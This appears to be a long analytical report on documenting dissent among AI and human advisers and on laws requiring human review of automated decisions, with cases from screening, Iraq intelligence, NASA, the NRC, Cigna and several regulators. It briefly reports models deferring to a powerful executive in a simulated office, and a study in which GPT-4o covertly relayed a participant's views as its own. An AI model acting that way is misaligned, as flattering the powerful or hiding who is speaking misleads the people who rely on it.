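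The NHS eventually learns something about a woman's health whether or not it recalls her after screening. Most offices find it harder to check their decisions, because a decision often prevents them from learning what would have happened otherwise. If the footbridge engineer accepts a lone adviser's warning and closes the bridge, nobody will learn whether it would have held. An employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

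Offices also have fewer cases. If an office overrules 40 dissents in a year and none proves right, the true rate of wrongly overruled dissents could still be as high as about 7 per cent, which is worse than the arbitrators' record in Warren's study. The AI adviser may also have changed by the time the outcome is known, since companies replace their models far more often than once every three years.

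GEMINI's researchers know that 11 of the 55 flags the senior readers accepted were right, but they are still waiting for three-year results on the 1,290 the senior readers rejected.

### What carries over to other work

Several parts of the screening process don't depend on having thousands of similar cases. An organization can decide in advance which disagreements need further review and who is qualified to do it. It can have the reviewer examine the primary evidence before seeing the advisers' answers, as Warren's arbitrators did. It also needs to set aside enough of the reviewer's time, because adding an adviser could more than double the number of disagreements, as it did at Centre 1.

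The organization can also record a reviewer's reasons for rejecting a dissent without requiring a long explanation. GEMINI's senior readers gave reasons that fitted into a few categories. In 54 per cent of the rejected cases, the earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and in 30 per cent, the marked area looked benign. A tally like this can show how to improve the adviser. If a reviewer keeps rejecting warnings because of a document that the adviser never saw, the organization should give the adviser that document.

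Someone also has to notice when an AI system hasn't given an answer. The system in Warren's study couldn't process 8.7 per cent of the women's images, and those cases would still need two human readers. In GEMINI, images from 4,992 women never reached the AI system because of an old coding error. An organization that treats a missing answer as a lack of objections would miss a failure like that.

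The arbitrators' scepticism is harder to copy safely. Of the 8,732 cases they reviewed, 8,148 involved no cancer, so someone who doubts most flags will usually be right. If half of an adviser's warnings about suppliers were sound, doubting most of them would do a lot of damage. The arbitrators had also earned their confidence by reading thousands of images a year and seeing in the clinic what happened to the women they recalled. A procurement officer who settles a dozen disagreements a year doesn't get that kind of training.

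Screening also involves a narrow question that doctors can often answer with a biopsy. When advisers disagree about whether a city should spend its money on bridges or buses, they may be disagreeing about priorities, and no later event will prove one of them right. An office that consults chatbots also usually can't adjust a threshold to get fewer false alarms. It can reword its prompts, but it would have to test the effect on its own cases.

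When an office has little data on outcomes, it can still use the NHS method of reviewing old cases. It could give an uninvolved colleague the original file and the advisers' answers, withhold the decision and what happened next, and ask whether they would have acted on the dissent. This would show whether another competent person would have overruled the dissent on the same evidence, but not whether the dissent was right.

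## How agencies record dissent among human advisers

An office can review an old dissent only if somebody wrote it down where later readers can find it. American intelligence agencies have long recorded dissents, but readers don't always see them. The agencies' October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons contained several dissents, but the version published three days later made them vague or left them out.

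### What the State Department's analysts disputed

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, and any of them can add a dissent to the text. In September 2002, senators expecting to vote soon on a resolution about Iraq asked for an estimate of the country's weapons of mass destruction. Estimates normally take months, but this one took about three weeks.

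CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), a set of declassified excerpts, reports that most agencies believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons but saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get them.

INR also disputed two pieces of evidence. The first was Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. INR thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, because experts at the Department of Energy considered them poorly suited to centrifuges, Iraq wanted very large quantities, and the buyers had taken unusually little care to hide what they were doing. INR called the second, reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, "highly dubious".

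The Department of Energy shared INR's view of the tubes, though it agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The head of Air Force intelligence disputed the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. He thought the small size of a new drone strongly suggested that its main role was reconnaissance, although it could also deliver such weapons.

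Searches after the 2003 invasion found no weapons stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme, so INR had been right to doubt the nuclear evidence. The judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was also wrong, but the declassified excerpts contain no dissent from it, and recording dissent can't reveal a mistake that every adviser makes.

### Sixty pages from the claim

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traced what happened to these dissents. The Department of Energy's view of the tubes appeared in brackets directly after the majority's. INR's main objection came at the end of the key judgments (the summary at the front of the estimate), and the opening paragraph referred readers to it.

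INR's objection about uranium was much harder to find. INR had put it in a two-page box meant for the nuclear section. While formatting the estimate, staff split the box in two and moved the discussion of the tubes to an annex. They mistakenly moved the sentence about uranium too, leaving it about 60 pages from the claim it disputed. INR's analysts edited their text after the move and didn't notice the mistake.

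The estimate's phrase "most agencies" was also misleading. On the tubes, the majority included two agencies that collect intercepted communications and satellite images but don't weigh all the evidence. The four agencies that do were evenly split, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on one side and the Department of Energy and INR on the other.

The number of recorded dissents also didn't show how many people disagreed. One INR analyst rejected the claim about drones but didn't join the Air Force's dissent, and told the committee that the rush was probably the reason. An organization that hurries its advisers shouldn't assume that those who don't record a dissent agree.

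### What the public version left out

On 4 October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, with key judgments adapted from the classified estimate.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | INR's alternative view included | INR's view omitted |
| Aluminium tubes | Department of Energy named as disagreeing | "Some" specialists disagree |
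| Drones | Air Force dissent included | Dissent omitted; "most analysts" hold the majority view |
| Production of chemical weapons | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |

The reasons for these changes were fairly ordinary. The official in charge of the paper had told its drafters to avoid "we" because he didn't know whether it would name the intelligence agencies as its author. He called this a matter of style, but deleting "we judge" and "we assess" turned judgments into statements of fact. The drafters could have expressed doubt without "we", as a similar paper from 1998 had done with words such as "probably" and "apparently". An instruction to a synthesizer to write concisely and avoid the first person could have the same effect.

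Officials said they didn't name the agencies that disagreed about the tubes because doing so might have shown Iraq which cover story would be believable. That is a real security concern, but without the names, readers didn't know that the dissent came from the government's own nuclear experts. The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, and that omitting the dissenters' names had given an incomplete picture of the debate.

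The public couldn't compare the two versions until July 2003, after the invasion, when the White House released excerpts from the classified one. The Parliament of Australia's appendix *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words that had been missing from the public version. The copy of the full estimate that the CIA released in June 2004 had text on only 14 of its 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive (2004).

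Some later government reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration, also omitted INR's dissent (Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

### NASA's formal dissent

The declassified excerpts include INR's reasons but no answer to them. NASA, the US space agency, requires managers to answer a formal dissent. Under its governance handbook (NASA, 2020), team members can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent must have a sound rationale and concern something important enough for higher management to review. An older set of slides, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, lists remarks that don't qualify, such as "The other alternative is better."

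NASA (2024) sets out how space flight projects should handle dissent. If time permits, the people who disagree write one document together. It contains the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and likely effects, and their recommendations. A representative of each view must approve it. It then goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. In urgent cases, the two sides can present their views orally and write them up afterwards.

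Management must document its decision in the project's record and send it to the dissenter. A manager who overrules a dissent has to explain why to the dissenter and to more senior managers. The dissenter can appeal one level at a time, up to the head of NASA. Both NASA documents have passed their printed expiry dates, so the details may have changed.

Writing the document together seems to be the most useful step. Before the Iraq estimate, a CIA analyst and his INR counterpart discussed whether Niger could supply Iraq with uranium and, in the CIA analyst's words, "agreed to disagree". Under NASA's procedure, they would have had to write down the facts they both accepted, such as who controlled the mines, and where their reasoning diverged.

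### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Its differing professional opinion programme is for employees and contractors who disagree with a position the agency has already adopted (NRC 2015). A separate process covers disagreements about drafts.

When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file a differing opinion, a panel reviews it and reports to a senior manager. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC agreed, and one or more of its staff filed differing opinions.

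An earlier version of the procedure, NRC (2004), allowed 120 days for a decision, with extensions for complex cases. In the case above, a review that took all 120 days would have ended too late, after the 62 days were over. The current version, NRC (2023), adds a rapid resolution process and lets more managers decide cases.

On 6 October 2008, an NRC employee filed a nine-page opinion about how the agency planned to close a long-running reactor safety issue. The programme's manager accepted it the same day, and a panel was in place by early November. The case file, released by the NRC (2010), includes the opinion, the memos that set up the review, and the manager's response to an appeal. The appeal was still under way in July 2009, nine months after the filing.

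| | NASA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dissent | Team members | Employees and contractors |
| What they write | A joint document with the other side | Their own opinion, which a panel then reviews |
| Who responds | The next level of management | A senior manager, after the panel reports |
| Where an appeal goes | Up one level at a time, to the head of the agency if necessary | In the 2008 case, to the agency's executive director for operations |
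| What the agency keeps | The documented decision, in the project's record | A case file |

### Whether the procedures work

There is little evidence on how well either procedure works. NASA's slides refer to numerous dissents that led to improvements, but successes alone can't show how many good dissents managers rejected or how many people kept quiet. The handbook also forbids retribution, but that isn't evidence that none occurs. An agency could look for retribution by comparing dissenters' later promotions with those of similar colleagues.

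The NRC has reviewed its programme several times. Its inspector general audited it in 2000 (*Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*), and a panel that included a union representative began another evaluation in March 2001. In a later review, the NRC collected staff concerns and drafted recommendations to address the most common ones.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, argues that the NRC should hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them. This concern would be greater for an office with AI advisers, because AI advisers can produce objections far faster than people can review them.

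### What a dissent record should contain

A usable dissent record has five parts. For the footbridge, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim disputed | The bridge can safely stay open until its next annual inspection |
| Evidence | The inspection report describes corrosion on the north bearing |
| What would settle it | A measurement of how much sound metal is left in the bearing |
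| Decision owner's reply | Keep the bridge open, because photographs show only surface rust; measure the bearing to confirm |
| Date for review | In two weeks, or as soon as the measurement arrives |

The record should quote the disputed claim exactly and identify the dissenter. For an AI adviser, that means listing the model and its version, the prompt, and the documents it received. Any summary of the decision should mention the dissent next to the disputed claim.

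The Iraq case shows why it helps to write down what would settle a disagreement. On 9 October 2002, eight days after the agencies finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents about the supposed uranium deal. An INR analyst quickly suspected they were fake, partly because of what he called a "funky" stamp. The CIA's analysts didn't ask for copies, because they thought they already had the text and would learn nothing new from the documents. A CIA representative apparently picked up a set at a meeting and filed it away. The documents later turned out to be forgeries. If the estimate had listed the original documents as evidence that could settle INR's objection, the CIA's analysts would have had a clear reason to examine them.

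A scheduled review could also have helped, because it would have given somebody the job of correcting the estimate. The day after the agencies finished it, the CIA's deputy director told senators that the reports about African uranium weren't "very credible". Within a week the CIA had also persuaded the White House to remove the claim from a presidential speech. Yet the declassified excerpts still include, without a caveat, the claim that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium.

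### When an objection costs nothing

People who formally dissent may annoy their managers and damage their careers, so they have a reason to dissent only on things that matter. An AI adviser has no career to protect and will produce as many objections as someone requests, so the decision owner may learn very little from the mere fact that it objected.

Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals that reach an office are seriously flawed. An adviser giving an honest assessment objects to 8 of the 10 flawed proposals and 9 of the 90 sound ones. When the adviser objects, the chance that the proposal is flawed is 8 ÷ 17, or about 47 per cent. If the office instead tells the adviser to argue against every proposal, all 100 receive objections, and the chance that a proposal with an objection is flawed stays at 10 per cent.

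An objection made on request can still be useful if it points to something the decision owner can check, such as a page about a corroded bearing, but the decision owner should judge it only on that evidence. The dissent record should therefore state whether the adviser disagreed when asked a neutral question or was told to find objections.

An AI adviser has no promotion to lose by dissenting, which is also an advantage, because fear keeps some people from raising good objections. However, some models in the simulated office did go along with a powerful executive.

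Offices can limit the noise by using NASA's threshold and recording an objection only if it cites evidence and would change the decision, its timing or its conditions. They could also ask the model the same neutral question several times. An objection that appears in one of ten answers is more likely to be noise than one that appears in all ten, though a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

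A more basic difference is that an AI adviser won't follow up its dissent. NASA's dissenters approve the written account of their views, read the reply and can appeal. INR's analysts had a chance to correct the misplaced sentence, though they missed it. An office that wants the same protection for an AI adviser's dissent has to assign someone to check that the record states the objection fairly and to send the objection to arbitration if the reply doesn't address it.

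### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate argues against a proposal because it is their job, whatever they really think. Assigning one ensures that a group hears objections even when everyone agrees or nobody dares to speak, and colleagues are less likely to resent a person who was told to disagree. In a 1990 analysis of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they received a devil's advocate's critique along with an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone.

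Sincere dissent seems to work better still. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Role-played dissent also tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed. One explanation is that people take an argument more seriously when somebody believes it enough to risk being unpopular. The experiments measured how people thought, not whether they reached correct decisions.

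An argument made on request can also mislead people who don't know it was requested. In June 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. A senior official had asked the writers to "lean far forward" and see how far the evidence would stretch. A note in the paper described this approach as "purposefully aggressive", but the agency's Middle East analysts thought the note didn't make their disagreement clear enough. Four days after publication, someone complained to the CIA's ombudsman that the paper was misleading.

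An AI adviser told to object is acting as a devil's advocate. If it reaches a different conclusion after being asked a neutral question, it is closer to a sincere dissenter, because its answer depends on the evidence rather than on an instruction to disagree. But it takes no personal risk by dissenting, and if people listen to dissenters because of that risk, its dissent may have less effect than a colleague's.

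### A language model that supports the minority

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help a junior member of a group disagree with senior colleagues. They recruited 96 people in South Korea and put them in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups used a text chat to discuss whom to promote or which contractor to hire. Their instructions led seniors to prefer the safe option and juniors the bold one.

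Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o questioned the majority's view in the chat after every eight messages. In the other half, GPT-4o did the same, and the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this, so they couldn't tell when a message came from the junior.

| Juniors' average results | No AI | AI raised its own objections | AI also relayed the junior's |
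|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalized when the AI raised its own objections, but they didn't feel safer. When the AI relayed their views, they felt less safe and less satisfied than with no AI. They also typed more, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

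Interviews suggest why the relay failed. Seniors often dismissed the AI's messages, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose argument was in one of those messages had to watch the group ignore it, without being able to say the argument was theirs. Another participant asked who would be answerable if a message from the AI changed the decision.

The evidence is limited because only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, and they were acting out assigned preferences. Neither task had a correct answer, so the study can't show whether the AI improved decisions. The groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80 per cent of the time.

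Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to reply briefly to the AI's objection before the group decides. They didn't test this, but it resembles NASA's rule that managers must answer a dissent. They also suggest that a hidden relay might still be worth having where open disagreement brings severe punishment. Elsewhere, a dissenter could use an AI system to find evidence or improve the wording, then enter the dissent under their own name.

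## Laws and official policies that require a human decision

A record of dissent is of little use if the person who signs the reply never read the dissent. Many laws now require a person to make or review decisions that affect people's rights, but it is much easier to check that someone signed a decision than that they used their own judgment. Courts and regulators therefore have to work out what counts as a real human decision.

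### When a score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the case of a woman, identified only as OQ, who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

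That defence mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If only the lender had made a decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

The judges disagreed with SCHUFA and ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan almost every time.

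The judges were worried about a gap in protection. On SCHUFA's reading of the law, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, because it had made no decision. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The ruling doesn't ban scoring. An automated decision is lawful if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

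A housing office might have three AI advisers assess each applicant and an officer who approves whatever the majority recommends. The panel determines the result, although no single adviser does, because the other two can outvote it. The CJEU has ruled only on a single score from an outside company, so nobody knows how it would treat a panel. Its concern about gaps in legal protection suggests that the office wouldn't escape Article 22 just by dividing the work among more systems. Article 22 is less of a concern for the footbridge engineer, because it covers only decisions about people.

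### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each request.

Cigna's PXDX system checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, the system marked it for denial. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. PXDX was much simpler than a modern AI adviser, but people can approve a chatbot's recommendations in batches just as easily.

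One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor himself. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been justified. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so it would have learned of few mistakes from appeals. It did hold its doctors accountable for speed, by sending them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

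Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from receiving care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Two Cigna members later sued in California, and Cigna called their lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

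Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denied it on medical grounds, and van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's signature. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, goes further by describing what the doctor has to do. An insurer may not let an AI system or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

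The Act sets no minimum time per case, and an insurer can still show its doctors a list of recommended denials. But no doctor could plausibly claim to have considered 50 medical histories in ten seconds. The Act's reach is limited because state insurance law generally doesn't cover health plans that employers fund themselves.

### What regulators look for

Employers can rely on automated decisions without realizing it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to an article published by Chambers, the ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

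Under the ICO's draft guidance, as summarized by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, a person would count as involved in a decision only if they have real authority, understand the basis of the system's output, and can challenge or override it. The UK has recently relaxed its limits on fully automated decisions, so an employer that doesn't meet these conditions isn't necessarily breaking the law, but it must tell applicants about the automation and let them contest the result or ask for human involvement.

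Permission to override a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will. From 2014, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They were short of time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined such problems in a report on flawed assumptions about human oversight (Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) advises organizations to match oversight to the level of risk and to document that oversight.

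The law firm DLA Piper recommends that organizations record and analyse overrides. This is sensible, but a low override rate can be misleading. If an adviser is right in 95 per cent of cases, an officer who catches all its mistakes will still agree with it 95 per cent of the time. Over 40 cases, there is about a 13 per cent chance that this officer would never overrule it (0.95 to the power of 40). A regulator who looked only at overrides could wrongly conclude that the officer was approving the adviser's answers without checking them.

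The time spent on each case and a log of which documents the officer opened would be better evidence than the officer's override rate. An even better check would be for the organization to occasionally include a finished case with a recommendation it knows to be wrong and see whether the officer objects. An officer who approves everything would miss all of these errors, even if their override rate looked plausible.

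### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. It splits the work of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 is mostly about the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the wording reproduced by the Council of Europe, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

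Laws rarely mention automation bias by name, but making overseers aware of it is a modest goal. In the flight simulations, training did not help students notice events that the aid had failed to announce. A provider might satisfy this part of Article 14 with a warning and some training material, and the overseer could still miss whatever the system fails to detect.

Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, and the system's log must identify those people. Separate verification matters because adding a second crew member who relied on the same automated aid didn't reduce errors in the flight simulations. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for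 policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An engineer with four minutes per bridge could reasonably argue that the support was missing. The deployer must also keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

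Six months is a short time to find out whether a dissent was right. In the breast-screening study, this took more than three years. The logs also don't have to include the overseer's reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so an organization that wants a proper dissent record has to create it separately. Because the GDPR limits how long organizations can keep personal data, the organization should decide in advance how long it needs the record and why.

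The EU AI Act has no rule for comparing several systems' answers, but using several could add to a firm's duties. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system. A firm that set up three chatbots to rank job applicants might become the provider of three such systems, with the testing and documentation duties that a developer normally has.

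The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 (Cooley), postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, people who object to an automated decision in the EU mainly have to rely on the GDPR, as OQ did.

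### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government sets the human role in a decision according to how much harm the decision could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 federal institutions and covers systems that only assist an officer as well as those that decide alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. The directive would therefore apply if an officer asked three chatbots whether to approve a benefit claim, but not if the officer used them to brainstorm ideas for a new benefit.

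The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete a questionnaire before using a system. The questionnaire places the system at one of four impact levels. At Levels I and II, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where the effects may be hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. The government kept this rule in the changes it proposed before revising the directive in 2025.

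The scoring of the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* can determine whether a human is required. A system can receive up to 169 points for risk. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for mitigation, such as consulting people and keeping audit trails, it can deduct 15 per cent from the risk score.

Take a system with 90 risk points:

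without enough mitigation = 90 ÷ 169 = 53 per cent (Level III)

with enough mitigation = (90 × 0.85) ÷ 169 = 45 per cent (Level II)

Good mitigation can thus remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. This may be reasonable if the mitigation lowers the risk, but an audit trail doesn't replace a person who could reconsider a refused benefit. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit, but for questions about risk it can make a system appear safer the less the department knows about it.

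Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, responsible for compliance. That official must ensure that the department documents the automated system's decisions. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also document every human override and use the findings to correct problems. It also proposed telling people who are refused a benefit how officers had used the system's output.

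Recording overrides would document disagreements between an officer and a system, but not between two systems. If two chatbots recommended approving a claim, a third recommended refusing it, and the officer approved it, the department would have no override to record. The third chatbot's reasons could go unrecorded even though the department had followed the procedure.

### American federal agencies

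*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (M-25-21), sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the label by adding a human reviewer. The phrase "a principal basis" also allows for more than one, so if three AI systems each weigh heavily in a decision, all three could qualify.

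Unlike the Canadian directive, the memorandum doesn't list decisions that only a human may make. Agencies must provide human oversight that is "suitable" for the use, test the system before deploying it, monitor it and train its operators. People harmed by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were doing this, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

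The memorandum requires something close to a dissent record. Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, someone in the agency who didn't help develop it must review the impact assessment and point out concerns or gaps. The agency must keep these comments and show them to the official who accepts the risk, who must sign. If the system later causes harm, investigators can see what the official knew.

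However, the official signs once for a whole use of AI, such as screening disability claims, not for each claim. The claims officer who later follows a bad recommendation is a different person, and the memorandum doesn't require that officer to record reasons. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements in writing, though the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. Small pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum requirements.

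### "Effective challenge" in banks

American banks have long used statistical models to make lending decisions and estimate losses, and their supervisors expect somebody to question those models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators in April, calls this "effective challenge". The people who do it need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organization to get changes made.

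These qualities would have helped in several of the earlier cases. The junior lawyer in Kansas lacked the standing to question a senior colleague's research. Cigna's medical directors presumably had the expertise to judge a blood test, but according to the former employees, the process never required them to use it.

The guidance is also the only one of these rules that addresses several models making the same mistake. It advises banks to assess the risk of their models together as well as one by one, including the risk from "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies". The mistyped load figure that misled all three of the footbridge engineer's advisers is an example of this risk. Someone who assessed each adviser separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

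The guidance doesn't apply to generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators excluded because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for information on these systems. A bank that consults three chatbots about a loan can follow the principle voluntarily. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

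| Rule | Who is responsible | What they must or should record | Using several systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | The insurer; a qualified health professional makes each decision | Written policies on how the insurer uses and oversees the tool | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider and the deployer, which must assign trained overseers | Automatic logs, for at least six months | No specific rule |
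| Canada's directive | A senior official, normally an assistant deputy minister | The impact assessment and the system's decisions | No specific rule |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency; a named official signs to accept the risk | The impact assessment, including the independent reviewer's comments | No specific rule |
| US bank guidance | The bank, which should make individuals responsible for key tasks | An inventory of models; recommendations, responses and exceptions | Advises banks to assess shared risks, but excludes generative AI |

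An organization could comply with any of the five rules and still lose the reasons an AI adviser gave for disagreeing with the others. Regulators wrote most of these rules for one system with one overseer. An organization that consults a panel therefore has to add its own requirement to keep each adviser's answer and the decision owner's reply.

### Who gets the blame at work

Employers often tell staff that they are responsible for whatever they produce with AI. The City of Boston, for example, asks employees in its 2023 guidelines on generative AI to check everything the AI produces. It compares the technology to autocorrect, which can change the meaning of a sentence even though the writer remains responsible for it. Holding the writer responsible is fair for a letter that takes a minute to reread, but less fair when an officer has to get through 200 recommendations a day.

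No one seems to have a good count of how often employers discipline people for AI errors that nobody caught, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile it and hadn't checked the result. He accepted full responsibility, and King Features, which had supplied the list to the newspaper, stopped working with him because he had broken its ban on AI. The writer was clearly at fault, and he was also the easiest person to drop, but King Features had sent out the list without catching the invented titles, and the newspaper had printed it without having its own editors review it.

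A few months later, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. An academic had found that the report cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used GPT-4o for some of the work. This time the firm paid, probably because the government's contract was with the firm and not with the individuals who wrote the footnotes. Neither case shows what usually happens, since journalists are more likely to report embarrassing errors in published work than a private warning to a clerk.

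Experiments suggest that people who overrule a correct AI system are especially likely to be blamed. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, members of the public read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and was sued. About 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73 per cent when an AI system had found the bleed and 50 per cent when the AI system had also missed it.

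This creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep dissent records, because a decision owner who overrules an adviser leaves written proof of the warning. With three advisers, it is more likely than with one that some adviser will turn out to have been right, even if it also raised many false alarms. People may respond by following every warning or by not consulting the panel at all.

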